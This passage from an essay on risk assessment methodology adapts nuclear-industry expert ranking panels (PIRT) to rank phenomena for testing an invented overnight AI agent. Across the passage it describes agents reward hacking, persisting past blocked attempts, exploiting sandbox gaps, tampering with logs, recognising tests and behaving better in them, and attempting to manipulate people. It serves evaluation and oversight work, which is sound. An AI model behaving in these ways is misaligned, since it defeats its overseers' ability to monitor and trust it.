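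Evaluators won't always have access to an agent's reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour. They can also look for misreading by running the same task with vague permissions and with very clear ones. If the clear wording greatly reduces forbidden actions, misreading probably caused many of them. If it makes no difference, the panel should look for another explanation.

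It is better to define entries by behaviour and note the suspected mechanisms alongside. An entry such as "the model has a hidden goal" would mostly collect votes on competing theories, and an evaluator could observe little that would settle them. Defining entries by behaviour is a serious problem for predicting behaviour from the table, however, because two agents that show the same behaviours could act very differently in a new setting. An entry should be split when its mechanisms call for different remedies. For example, an agent may break an early rule because the scaffold has dropped it from the text the model reads, or because the model gives the rule too little weight even though it is still there. A change to the scaffold's memory would fix only the first problem.

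Evaluation awareness could mislead evaluators if the agent recognises a test and behaves better than usual, but this wouldn't change what happens on a real night. The agent could also mistake a real night for an exercise and attack a stranger's server because it thinks the server is part of the exercise. The panel should therefore judge the importance of evaluation awareness by the risk of this mistake, and account for misleading test results when it rates how much anyone knows about the other entries.

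### Entries that overlap

The 2001 panel had separate entries for the conditions under which a fuel rod bursts, when it bursts and the size of the opening. All three concern the same event, but each can vary without the others. An AI panel could use this as a test and keep two entries separate if it can describe two runs that differ in only one of them. Persistence and reward hacking pass this test, because an agent may try six honest fixes in a row or fake a result without trying any.

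Planted instructions and coordination are harder to separate. Agents in the Hugging Face incident received assignments from other agents through the message board and may have treated them as instructions, so a message like this could fall under either entry. The table lists it under coordination if the sender is another agent working at the same time. This boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but it ensures that members vote on the same thing.

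The breadth of an entry also affects its rank. Everyone would probably rate "misalignment" highly important, but this would not help anyone choose a test. If the panel split cyber skill into twenty techniques, each might look minor even though the skill as a whole was decisive. A sensible entry is one that a single test, or a small group of related tests, could address.

### Things nobody has seen

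A panel that listed only documented behaviour would always lag behind what models do. Before July 2026, AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A list made that June from past incidents alone might well have left out attempts to manipulate real people.

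However, a list open to anything imaginable would never end. A workable rule is to include an unobserved phenomenon if someone can write down, step by step, how it would change the figure of merit using only what the scenario provides. The panel marks the entry as unobserved and separately records which ideas it rejected and why.

Log tampering is a good candidate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to alter the records of their earlier actions. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which this had worked by 13 July, but point out that successful tampering might leave no trace. An overnight agent that deleted a warning before anyone saw it would have more time for further attempts. Deleting the warning would make little difference in the present scenario, where nobody looks at the logs until morning, but it could matter a great deal to a company with staff on call.

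No rule can produce an entry for something nobody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends leaving a margin in the risk estimate for such surprises. The 2001 panel advised testing heavily used fuel, partly so that effects nobody had yet recognised could appear. The equivalent for the overnight agent would be a few full-length runs in a realistic copy of the company's systems, with reviewers reading everything the agent did rather than checking only for the ten listed phenomena.

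The panel also needs some way to tell when it can stop listing. A rough check comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Two halves of the panel could make their lists separately. If one half lists $a$ phenomena, the other lists $b$, and $c$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{a \times b}{c}$$

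To use invented figures, if one half of the panel lists 18 phenomena, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 22.5. The two halves have found 21 between them, so perhaps one or two are missing. The calculation assumes that the halves overlook things independently, but people who have read the same papers will tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. An estimate close to the number found is therefore only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete. If the estimate is much higher than the number found, the panel should keep listing. With only five matches, for example, the estimate would be 54, against 28 found.

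## Choosing and running the panel

Judging the ten phenomena on the overnight agent's list requires different kinds of knowledge. Someone who trains language models may have a good idea why an agent keeps trying after an error, but not know how soon the company's staff read the logs. The panel needs people who can judge each phenomenon, and it has to stay small enough for them to argue with one another.

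### Small panels agree, large panels vote

Before 2001, nuclear panels typically had six to eight members. According to the NRC's report on loss-of-coolant accidents, panels of that size could usually debate a phenomenon until they agreed, then record a single rank. A member who still disagreed could have an exception noted. The NRC's later fire exercise had seven fire scientists on its panel, and a team from Sandia National Laboratories ran the meetings.

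The 2001 panel had 22 members, partly because the NRC wanted one panel to cover three different accidents and carry its experience from one to the next. It wasn't practical for 22 people to debate every phenomenon until they agreed, so the members voted, and only where they had a firm opinion. Many rows received three to seven votes. Only two members voted on the importance of the row about cladding's crystal structure as it cools. Both chose "high", so the row received an importance ratio of 100, the same score that gas pressure received from seven voters.

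The firm-opinion rule keeps out guesses. The panel expected a firm opinion to come from direct experience, though members could also draw on work in related fields. But people who have spent years on a phenomenon are the most likely to vote on it, and they may also be the most likely to think it matters. The rule also favours confident people, who aren't necessarily the best informed. An AI panel could keep the rule but ask voters to record the experience behind each vote. It should also set a minimum number of votes per row in advance, perhaps five out of nine, and look for another expert when a row falls short.

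Voting suits the ranking of AI phenomena better than consensus does, even on a small panel. Specialists disagree about why AI agents behave as they do, and a single agreed rank would hide how much they disagree. However, members may vote without first debating their differences.

### Running the meetings

A facilitator keeps the discussion on the chosen scenario and the figure of merit, and gets members to give reasons for their ranks. Getting those reasons was difficult on the 2001 panel, which Boyack facilitated. Members often gave them aloud while Boyack was pressing them to finish the agenda, and someone later had to extract them from a transcript. Some of the reasons contradicted each other, but the panel lacked time to explore the contradictions immediately and went back only to those that affected phenomena likely to attract a lot of money or effort.

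An AI panel could avoid some of this by having one person run the discussion and another write down members' reasons, which each member checks before the meeting ends. The facilitator shouldn't vote, but needs to know enough about agents to notice when two members are using "reward hacking" to mean different things.

The 2001 panel also had tutorials, in which members and outside researchers explained how the accidents unfold and how cladding behaves. The panel concluded that these tutorials work best when the speaker knows the data well. It also wanted presentations of computer calculations to cover the code's limitations. The equivalent for the overnight agent would be a live demonstration, a talk on the permissions and the filter, and an account of earlier tests from someone who ran them. Each speaker should say what they were unable to test. Members should also read a few complete records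 of the agent's runs, because a summary depends on someone's judgement about which events were important.

The 2001 panel split into two groups for the detailed work, one for analysis and one for experiments. Members found it easier to give their opinions in the smaller groups, and the panel recommended the arrangement for other large exercises. Splitting the vote as well would be risky with nine members.

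Groups of four or five could draft the definitions, but voting within each group would leave very few votes per row and separate the people who know the agent from those who know the barriers around it.

### Nine seats for the overnight agent

The panel's expertise has to match the scenario. In the fire exercise, for example, knowing fire science isn't enough to judge when operators would abandon a control room. For the overnight agent, the panel needs six kinds of knowledge. The members below are invented.

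| Knowledge | Seats | Who might fill them | Entries they would know best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | A researcher at the model's developer; a university researcher who trains models | Persistence, reward hacking |
| Agent engineering | 1 | The engineer who built the company's scaffold | Loss of instructions, planted instructions, coordination |
| Evaluation design | 2 | A tester from a government institute; another from an independent organisation | Evaluation awareness, misread authorisation |
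| Security | 2 | Someone paid to break into clients' systems; someone who defends a company network | Cyber skill, sandbox misconfiguration |
| Domain of harm | 1 | An administrator of a public site for software packages | Whether an outside system would accept a forbidden upload |
| Deployment operations | 1 | The manager in charge of the company's overnight runs | Gaps or delay in monitoring |

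A panel of nine is slightly larger than the usual nuclear panel. The extra seats allow a second person each for training, evaluation and security, where people in different jobs are likely to have seen different evidence. The seat for the domain of harm changes most from one scenario to another. If the concern were help with biological weapons, that seat, and probably a second, would go to biologists.

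Sponsors may struggle to find people who understand both AI and the harm in question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists this shortage among the limits of human experts, along with their cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* expects the overlap between the two kinds of expertise to be smaller for biology than for cybersecurity. A panel can partly address the problem by combining people with different expertise, provided the tutorials give them enough shared knowledge to follow each other's reasoning.

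### Private evidence and private interests

Staff at the model's developer may have seen thousands of internal runs, and they know how the company trained the model. Outsiders often have to take such evidence on trust. Anterola and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies' safety thresholds, which often rely on internal tests that third parties can't easily verify. But the developer's staff also have a conflict of interest, because their employer may face expensive tests and a later release if the panel ranks reward hacking as important and poorly understood.

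The nuclear panel included people from industry despite this problem. Eight of its 22 members worked for companies that supplied reactors or fuel, four of them for Westinghouse. Another worked for a plant operator, and one for the industry's Electric Power Research Institute. Four came from American universities and three from safety organisations in France, Germany and Finland. The rest were consultants or worked at research institutes. The NRC had no member on the panel, but one of its staff helped plan the exercise and assisted at every meeting.

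Industry's influence went beyond its members on the panel. The Electric Power Research Institute suggested the industry members and sponsored one consultant's participation. Employees of Westinghouse and Framatome helped give the tutorial on pressurised-water reactors, and an employee of Global Nuclear Fuel gave the one on boiling-water reactors. Researchers had interests too, since many members were working on heavily used fuel and the panel's findings would help the NRC plan research on it. University and laboratory members therefore weren't automatically disinterested, though none of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly.

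The arrangement was easier to defend because the suppliers were rivals, so an engineer from one company could challenge a convenient claim by another. It also helped that the NRC, which would act on the results, was separate from the companies it regulated. An AI developer that sponsors its own exercise would choose the panel, hold most of the evidence and then decide what to test. It should at least let an outside body choose the facilitator and most of the panel.

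Outsiders on an AI panel can also have conflicts of interest. An independent tester may depend on the developer for access to the next model, and a university researcher may hope for a job there. The following rules would let readers take these interests into account, though they would not remove them.

1. Before joining, each member declares their employer, recent funding, shares in AI companies, and any reliance on the developer for access or income. The panel publishes the declarations with the table.
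2. People employed by the developer or by the company using the agent fill no more than three of the nine seats. The panel reports its results with and without their votes.
3. All members see confidential evidence under the same agreement. If the developer refuses, two outside members inspect it and write a summary that the whole panel can read.
4. Evidence that no outsider has inspected cannot raise a phenomenon's knowledge rating.
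5. Any member may write a short dissent, including what evidence would change their mind. The panel prints it beside the row, and the facilitator may not edit it.

Of these rules, developers are most likely to resist the fourth. Suppose the company's engineers say they understand the sandbox's gaps well because they checked every permission last week. If the panel ignores that check, it may recommend a test the company has already done. The company can avoid this by showing the results to two outsiders, on site if the results can't leave the building. That takes less effort than repeating the work.

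Publishing members' names with their votes makes them accountable, but an employee may hesitate to contradict their employer in print. The panel could instead publish votes by type of employer, but with only nine members, readers could often work out who voted for what. Employees therefore need a written promise from their employer not to punish them for their votes.

### Estimates in private, then an argument

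The 2001 panel concluded that written ballots worked less well than voting in meetings, because members who voted alone didn't hear the reasons behind other people's views. In a meeting, however, a junior member may follow the most senior person in the room.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts learn from each other's reasons without group pressure. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing and privately give estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and differ, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the estimates settle.

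SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used a modified version in which experts discuss their first estimates openly and then revise them. Its researchers wanted to know how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. For a given step in an attack, they named a task from a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest task an AI model could reliably do. The experts then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to write working malware. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Experienced forecasters questioned the experts' reasons during the discussion.

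*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports nine cybersecurity experts' estimates for one of the nine attack scenarios. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark task got harder. The experts differed widely in how confident they were about judging their own uncertainty, which is another reason to be careful with a rule that lets only people with firm opinions vote. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

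A phenomena ranking panel could use the same sequence without the numerical estimates. Members would vote privately, see the anonymous spread of votes, argue, and vote privately again. A record of both votes would show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. If eight members moved towards the developer's position after its researcher spoke, readers could check whether the researcher had presented new evidence.

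### Simulated panelists

SaferAI found that the human procedure could take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so its researchers also used language models as simulated experts. They wrote five profiles of cybersecurity specialists, with the help of another language model, and told a model to answer as each one. One profile described a leader of authorised practice attacks who cared a great deal about stealth. The model analysed the benchmark task, gave an estimate, checked it for over- or underconfidence, and explained it. The researchers then averaged the five answers.

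Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts'. When estimating quantities, the simulated experts often predicted a significantly smaller effect from AI than the humans did. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI, where the humans disagreed most. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an earlier check in which the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. That result is hard to interpret because nobody knew which group was right.

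Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked five simulated experts to predict it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading commercial models in the study, the predictions correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

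These results are good, but a ranking panel has a harder task. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The simulated experts were evidently relying on what they knew about familiar systems, and they would know much less about an unreleased agent. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had been shown, as a new frontier model usually is. Their stated ranges contained the true answer only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

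Five profiles running on one model share the same training and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers. Human experts have this problem too, but probably to a lesser degree. If the simulated experts run on the same model as the overnight agent, that model's output also influences which of its own behaviours are chosen for testing.

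The best argument for simulated panelists is that a facilitator can easily question them repeatedly. Lorenz and Fritz noticed a consistent gap between their simulated panels and a human panel on a ransomware question. They read the explanations and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, and the estimates became consistent once they reworded the question. A facilitator could test the definitions of the ten phenomena in the same way before the human panel meets. If half the simulated experts think that "persistence" includes moving on to another bug, the definition needs to be clearer. The facilitator could also remove one piece of evidence at a time to see which rankings depend on it.

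*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says simulated experts might replace or supplement human experts within a structured process. For the overnight agent, the evidence supports using them as a supplement. The panel could publish the simulated experts' votes separately, and panel members could respond to any argument they had missed, but people should hold all nine seats.

### How accurate are the experts?

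A careful procedure can still produce a wrong ranking. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating AI progress. A panel with the same tendency might rank cyber skill too low because its members were picturing last year's agents.

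That evidence concerns forecasts of progress, however, while a ranking panel judges one existing system. People can be wrong about how fast agents will improve and still be right that a badly configured filter matters more than a long memory. The panel can also reduce this error by looking at recent results from the agent itself. That helps less with phenomena nobody has measured, where the panel relies most on judgement.

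The 2001 nuclear panel provides some evidence about the reliability of rankings, although it wasn't designed to test this. Its analysis group rated, in two separate tables, how well engineers understood the free volume inside a fuel rod. In one, all seven voters said it was partly known, because cracks in the pellets made the data scatter. In the other, all five said it was known. The tables served different calculations, and the panel's interpretation of the knowledge question shifted, either of which could explain the difference. Because both votes were unanimous, neither table alone would have shown the disagreement.

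To test reliability properly, a sponsor would give the same list and briefing to a second panel and compare the ranks. For the overnight agent, the sponsor could afford to do this for a few phenomena, starting with those that would cost the most to test. Agreement would not prove the panels right, since both might share a mistaken view of the agent.

Facilitators can also test individual members' judgment. SaferAI's researchers gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is too few to establish much, but the exercise is easy to copy. Evaluators could run several short tests of the overnight agent and keep the results sealed. Before the first vote, the facilitator could ask each member to predict those results. Members who predicted badly could stay on the panel, but they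 would have a reason to hold their opinions less firmly.

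## Voting on importance and knowledge

Suppose a member of the panel assessing the overnight agent does not know what would happen if the agent met other agents on a public website. If the facilitator asks only how important coordination is, that member may well answer "high", because a large effect is hard to rule out. Earlier nuclear panels tended to vote this way, so the NRC's 2001 panel voted on knowledge separately.

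### The two scales

The NRC panel ranked a phenomenon high if it had a dominant effect on the figure of merit, medium if the effect was moderate and low if it was small. It also tied each rank to how carefully engineers should model the phenomenon in a computer code. High-ranked phenomena should have explicit, accurate models, medium ones can have somewhat less accurate models, and almost any model will do for low ones.

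The knowledge scale is less precise than its boundaries at 25% and 75% of full understanding suggest, because nobody can say what full understanding of a bursting fuel rod would be. The middle category, "partially known", is also very wide. All seven voters put "rewet", the return of liquid water to the hot cladding, in that category, and noted in their written reason that it belonged near the bottom. It still received the same score as any other phenomenon that all the voters called partially known.

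"Dominant" and "moderate" are vague too. Reactor panels could give them some meaning by asking whether a calculated temperature was sensitive to the phenomenon, but an AI panel has no comparable calculation. It could instead write down a mild and a severe condition for each phenomenon before voting. For persistence, the mild condition might be an agent that drops a bug as soon as something blocks it, and the severe condition an agent that keeps trying until its time runs out. Members would then judge how much the probability of a completed unauthorised action differs between the two:

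- **High:** the probability is at least twice as large in the severe condition.
- **Medium:** it is between 10% larger and twice as large.
- **Low:** it is less than 10% larger.

In the earlier invented example, a filter that let through half of the forbidden connections instead of 5% made success ten times as likely, so filter quality would rank high. Other boundaries would also work, as long as the panel chooses them before it votes.

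Phenomena also affect one another. For example, persistence matters more in an agent with good cyber skills, because repeated break-in attempts do no harm if they all fail. The 2001 panel discussed whether to judge linked phenomena together and decided to consider each one individually. An AI panel could do the same if members assume that everything else about the agent is as they expect it to be. A member voting on persistence would then assume the agent has the cyber skills they expect, rather than the best imaginable.

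### From votes to ratios

To summarise its votes, the NRC panel counted each "high" or "known" as 1, each "medium" or "partially known" as a half, and each "low" or "unknown" as 0. The importance ratio (IR) and the knowledge ratio (KR) are the averages of these values, multiplied by 100:

$$IR = 100 \times \frac{H + M/2}{H + M + L}$$

$$KR = 100 \times \frac{K + PK/2}{K + PK + UK}$$

Here $H$, $M$ and $L$ are the numbers of high, medium and low votes, and $K$, $PK$ and $UK$ are the numbers of known, partially known and unknown votes. The panel flagged a phenomenon if its IR was above 75 and its KR was below 75.

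The table below applies the same rule to three phenomena from the overnight agent's list, using invented votes. Nine members voted on the first two rows, and one member abstained from both votes on coordination.

| Phenomenon | High / medium / low | IR | Known / partial / unknown | KR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence after a blocked attempt | 6 / 2 / 1 | 78 | 1 / 4 / 4 | 33 | Flagged |
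| Sandbox misconfiguration | 8 / 1 / 0 | 94 | 7 / 2 / 0 | 89 | Important but known |
| Coordination among parallel agents | 4 / 0 / 4 | 50 | 0 / 2 / 6 | 13 | Not flagged |

Persistence received six high votes and two medium votes, which add up to 7 out of a possible 9, for an IR of 78. Its KR is 3 out of 9, or 33. Most members think persistence matters a great deal and hardly anyone thinks its effect is predictable, so it is an obvious candidate for testing. Sandbox misconfiguration scores even higher on importance, but members think they can already predict what a gap in the sandbox would do.

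A little algebra shows what these arbitrary cutoffs require. If $h$ and $l$ are the shares of voters who chose high and low, the importance ratio becomes

$$IR = 50 \times (1 + h - l)$$

An IR above 75 therefore means high votes outnumber low votes by more than half of all votes cast, which is a demanding standard. The knowledge cutoff is much easier to meet, because a row counts as poorly understood unless "known" votes lead "unknown" votes by at least half of the total. In the 2001 tables, for example, three members said they knew the effect of the highest steady temperature in a fuel test, four said it was partially known, and nobody chose unknown. The KR was 71, so the panel flagged it. If an AI panel applied the same cutoffs, nearly everything would probably pass the knowledge criterion, and almost every flag would depend on the importance votes.

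### When one vote decides

Persistence has the lowest IR that can pass the cutoff with nine voters. If one member changes from high to medium, the IR falls to 72 and the flag disappears. So the decision to run an expensive test may depend on whether one person finds the effect "dominant" or "moderate". The knowledge score is much more secure, because it would take eight one-step changes, such as from unknown to partially known, to raise the KR from 33 to at least the cutoff.

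One such step moves a ratio by 50 points divided by the number of voters, which is about 2 points with 22 voters, nearly 6 with nine, and 12.5 with four. The NRC panel warned readers about this in its table on separate-effects tests, which isolate one phenomenon or a few, because many rows had only a handful of votes.

An abstention can also remove a flag. If one of the six members who ranked persistence high had abstained, the IR would have been exactly 75, and the rule requires a score above 75. In the 2001 table on separate-effects tests, more than ten phenomena met one criterion but missed the other because they scored exactly 75. One of these was the oxide already on the cladding in tests that suddenly cool hot metal. It had three high and three medium votes for importance and a KR of 70, so changing one medium vote to high would have flagged it.

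A panel could recalculate each result with one vote moved one step in either direction, and mark the result as fragile if it changes. Moving the cutoff to 70 instead would only shift the problem to other rows. With the recalculation, persistence would be marked "flagged, fragile on importance". Sandbox misconfiguration would stay unflagged, because one step lowers its KR only to 83. This check takes a minute in a spreadsheet, and whoever pays for the tests can use it to see which results' reasons to read before relying on the score.

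### Two ways to score 50

Coordination received four high votes and four low votes, which gives an IR of 50. Eight medium votes would also give 50, because equal numbers of high and low votes cancel out in the formula with $h$ and $l$. But eight medium votes would mean that everyone expects a moderate effect. With four votes at each extreme, nobody expects one, and half the panel must be badly wrong unless the members were answering different questions.

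Both patterns occur in the NRC's tables, in rows that each have an IR of 50. All seven voters ranked the dimensions of the pellets and cladding medium for whole-plant calculations. For a test of how broken fuel moves inside a rod, two voters ranked cracking high and two ranked it low.

Members can disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they understand the question differently. Their written reasons help to tell which, as in the 2001 row on the ability of gas to move along the inside of a fuel rod and even out the pressure. Two members voted medium because very high local pressures would build up if the gas couldn't move. Five voted low because the accident lasts long enough for the gas to spread. These reasons are compatible, since the two members described what would happen if the gas were trapped and the five explained why it would not be.

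The panel noticed the same problem more generally. Members sometimes knew that a phenomenon was very unlikely, and this seems to have affected their importance votes. The panel recommended that future exercises deal with frequency explicitly.

The split over coordination could have the same cause. Suppose the panel described the severe condition as contact with other agents but forgot to state how often it would happen. Four members might then vote high because a group of agents could achieve far more than one, while the other four might vote low because an agent working alone will rarely meet a group.

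Frequency should count towards importance because the figure of merit is a probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent completes an unauthorised action on 0.2% of nights when it meets no other agents. If it meets a group on one night in 500, and has a 50% chance of success on those nights, the overall probability rises from 0.2% to about 0.3%, so coordination ranks medium. If it meets a group on only one night in 5,000, the probability rises to about 0.21%, and coordination ranks low. Members who had argued from opposite ends of the scale might then agree, or at least see that their disagreement is about how often agents meet.

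### Unimportant, on very little evidence

Coordination also has the lowest KR of the three rows, yet the rule drops it. The panel can therefore drop a phenomenon when it has the least evidence for judging that phenomenon's importance.

In the 2001 exercise, the NRC's table for whole-plant calculations included an effect in which fragments of a fuel pellet slide down into a swollen part of the cladding. Four of six voters ranked this movement low in importance and two ranked it medium, for an IR of 17. All five members who voted on knowledge called it unknown, for a KR of 0. It is hard to see how people who knew so little about the effect could be confident that it was small, although they may have had good reasons to think that even a large movement would hardly affect the plant as a whole.

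The subject stayed in the exercise because the panel used more than one table. In the table for integral tests, which put a fuelled rod through conditions close to those of the accident, all seven voters ranked it highly important to determine afterwards where the fuel had gone. That row had a KR of 30, so it was flagged. The NRC later commissioned a ranking exercise devoted to how fuel breaks up, moves and scatters.

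The overnight agent's panel may have only one table, so it needs another safeguard. It could list separately the phenomena that miss the importance cutoff but have a KR below 25, and ask members for the strongest evidence that each is unimportant. An argument from the setup might be enough, for example that backups have little effect on outside systems, whatever else anyone learns about them. If the only argument is that nobody has seen the phenomenon cause trouble, the panel should note that beside the rank.

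### Publishing the whole vote

For every row, the panel should print the full vote count, the number of abstentions, and a reason for each rank that received a vote. The NRC did most of this in 2001. Its appendices give a reason for each rank (high, medium or low) that at least one member chose, so a lone dissenter's argument appears beside the majority's. Six members rated the composition of the gas in a fuel rod as medium in importance because most of the heat passes through solid contact between the pellet and the cladding. The seventh rated it high because the gas affects how heat crosses the gap. A reader who expects the gap to stay open could decide that the seventh member was right.

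Later exercises published more detail. For coated-particle fuel, the NRC printed each panel member's rankings and reasons, and its report on the breaking and scattering of fuel includes all the panel's votes in appendices. Publishing individual votes with an AI table would let readers see whether the same few people had produced every high rank. It would also expose employees to pressure, so the panel would first have to agree on the protections described earlier.

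Readers need this detail because votes have to be interpreted. The 2001 panel could not advise the agency as a group because it wasn't set up as a formal federal advisory committee. As the NRC's *Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* explains, agency staff drew their own conclusions from the votes, the reasons given for them, the meeting transcripts and their notes.

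The same report shows how the reason for a rank can limit where the rank applies. In one accident, pressure shoots a control rod out of the reactor core and the power surges. The panel did not rank the rod's speed highly, although people often assume it is very important. Speed makes little difference as long as the rod leaves within a few hundred milliseconds, before the fuel heats up and damps the surge. Someone who read only the rank could wrongly apply it to a much slower event. Similarly, a low rank for coordination would need the words "for one agent working alone" beside it.

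Abstentions need reasons as well, because they drop out of both formulas. A member might abstain for any of these reasons:

- **No relevant experience.** The panel may need to find another expert.
- **A conflict of interest.** The member's employer might sell the filter under discussion, for example.
- **An unclear definition.** The panel should rewrite the entry and vote again.
- **The phenomenon cannot arise in this scenario.** Japan's atomic energy society, AESJ, gave its panel a separate "not applicable" option for importance, and an AI panel could copy it.

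"I don't know" and "nobody knows" also call for different responses. A security expert who has never studied groups of agents should abstain from the knowledge vote on coordination. A researcher who has studied them for years and still can't predict their effect should vote "unknown". If that researcher abstains out of modesty, the KR will be too high.

Readers can check whether an abstention could have changed the result by filling in the missing vote. For coordination, a ninth vote would have put the IR at 56 if high and 44 if low. Neither is near the cutoff, so the abstention did not affect the result.

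The panel should still not treat coordination as settled. It could mark a row as disputed whenever at least two members vote high and at least two vote low. The facilitator would then ask both sides what they had assumed, correct the description if necessary, and hold another private vote. If the split remains, the panel should publish it, because pressing members to agree on "medium" would produce a rank that none of them believes.

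### What counts as knowing

The knowledge vote is also ambiguous, because the NRC panel sometimes rated its knowledge of a quantity and sometimes its knowledge of the quantity's effect. One table contains both kinds of rating, as the written reasons show. Members called the gas pressure inside a fuel rod partially known because they were unsure how much gas the fuel had released, and they called the pressure of the surrounding coolant known because its effects were well known. Both answers are sensible, but the two KRs measure different things. The panel noticed the problem and identified which question it had answered for each group of phenomena.

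The overnight agent's sandbox could cause the same confusion. One member might vote "unknown" because nobody has checked tonight's permissions for mistakes. Another might vote "known" because an open route to a forbidden site has an obvious effect. The seven "known" votes in the invented table are about the effect, so they don't show that the sandbox is free of gaps.

AI behaviour raises a further question about causes. Evaluators can measure how often an agent ignores an early instruction without knowing why it does so. An AI panel should therefore vote on detection, prediction and explanation separately, using definitions such as these:

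| Question | Known | Partially known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** if this happened during a run, would reviewers find it in the records? | In trials, reviewers found at least nine cases in ten | Reviewers find some cases but miss or misjudge many | Nobody has tested a way to find it |
| **Prediction:** how much would it change the probability of a completed unauthorised action? | Members could predict the result of a new test to within a factor of two | Members know the direction, and the size to within a factor of ten | Members can't predict even that much |
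| **Explanation:** what causes it? | Evaluators changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as expected | Several explanations fit the evidence | No explanation has much support |

Only the prediction votes should go into the KR, because the ratio is meant to measure how well anyone can predict a phenomenon's effect on the figure of merit. Averaging all three answers would make the score ambiguous again. The panel can print the other two answers beside the KR.

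The answers will often differ. An agent's repeated attempts to get past a block leave obvious traces in its command log, so most members might call persistence easy to detect. But they might not be able to predict how often it leads to a completed upload, or explain why one agent gives up when another carries on. Evaluation awareness is harder to detect, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A badly configured sandbox may be easier to explain than to detect or predict, because an engineer can point to the faulty line in the permission file.

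Poor detection also limits prediction. If an agent bypasses a safeguard on 4% of nights and reviewers notice only half the cases, their records will show 2%. More runs would make the 2% figure more precise without bringing it closer to 4%. A panel could therefore disallow "known" votes on prediction for a phenomenon whose detection is "unknown".

With three knowledge votes and one importance vote on each of ten phenomena, each member casts 40 votes, which is manageable. With 40 phenomena and separate tables for the five phases of a run, each member would cast 800. A panel with a list that long could vote on importance and prediction first, then vote on detection and explanation only for phenomena that have an IR of at least 50 or are on the list of poorly understood ones.

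### Comparing phenomena in pairs

If six phenomena all have an IR of 100, votes of high, medium or low are too coarse to order them. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method, produces a finer ranking by comparing items two at a time. *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson, 1990) applies it to a reactor whose steam generators lose their water supply.

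For each pair, the experts decide which phenomenon has more influence on the outcome and by how much. On Saaty's scale, 1 means that the two are equally important, 3 means that one is slightly more important, and 9 means that its greater importance is beyond doubt. Suppose the overnight agent's panel considers sandbox misconfiguration twice as important as persistence and six times as important as coordination, and persistence three times as important as coordination. These invented judgements fill the following grid, in which each number compares the row with the column:

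| | Sandbox | Persistence | Coordination | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox misconfiguration | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Persistence | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Coordination | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

Every column has the proportions 6 to 3 to 1, and dividing each number by their total gives the weights. Real judgements seldom fit together so neatly. The general method treats the grid as a matrix $A$ and finds the weights $w$ that satisfy

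$$A w = \lambda w$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. When the comparisons are perfectly consistent, $\lambda$ equals the number of items, which is 3 here. Suppose the panel had called the sandbox only three times as important as coordination and left the other two judgements alone. The weights would become 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, and $\lambda$ would rise to about 3.05. The further $\lambda$ exceeds 3, the more the judgements contradict one another. The method can even cope with a loop, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. A facilitator could use $\lambda$ to find out which members should look at their comparisons again.

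The weights depend on the scale as well as on the judgements. Dimenna and Larson give the example of a buyer comparing three cars on price, comfort and dealer service. On a scale from 1 to 9, the cars' weights were 0.53, 0.23 and 0.24. The same opinions on a scale from 1 to 5 gave weights of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28. The first car still ranked first, but the other two swapped ranks. Dimenna and Larson conclude that nobody should read much into small differences between weights.

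The main cost is the number of comparisons. For $n$ phenomena it is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair takes 3 comparisons for three phenomena and 45 for ten. If each of the nine members made all 45, the panel would produce 405 judgements, and each should have a reason. A list of 64 phenomena, the length of one of the 2001 tables, would require 2,016 comparisons, which would take each member about 67 hours at two minutes per comparison.

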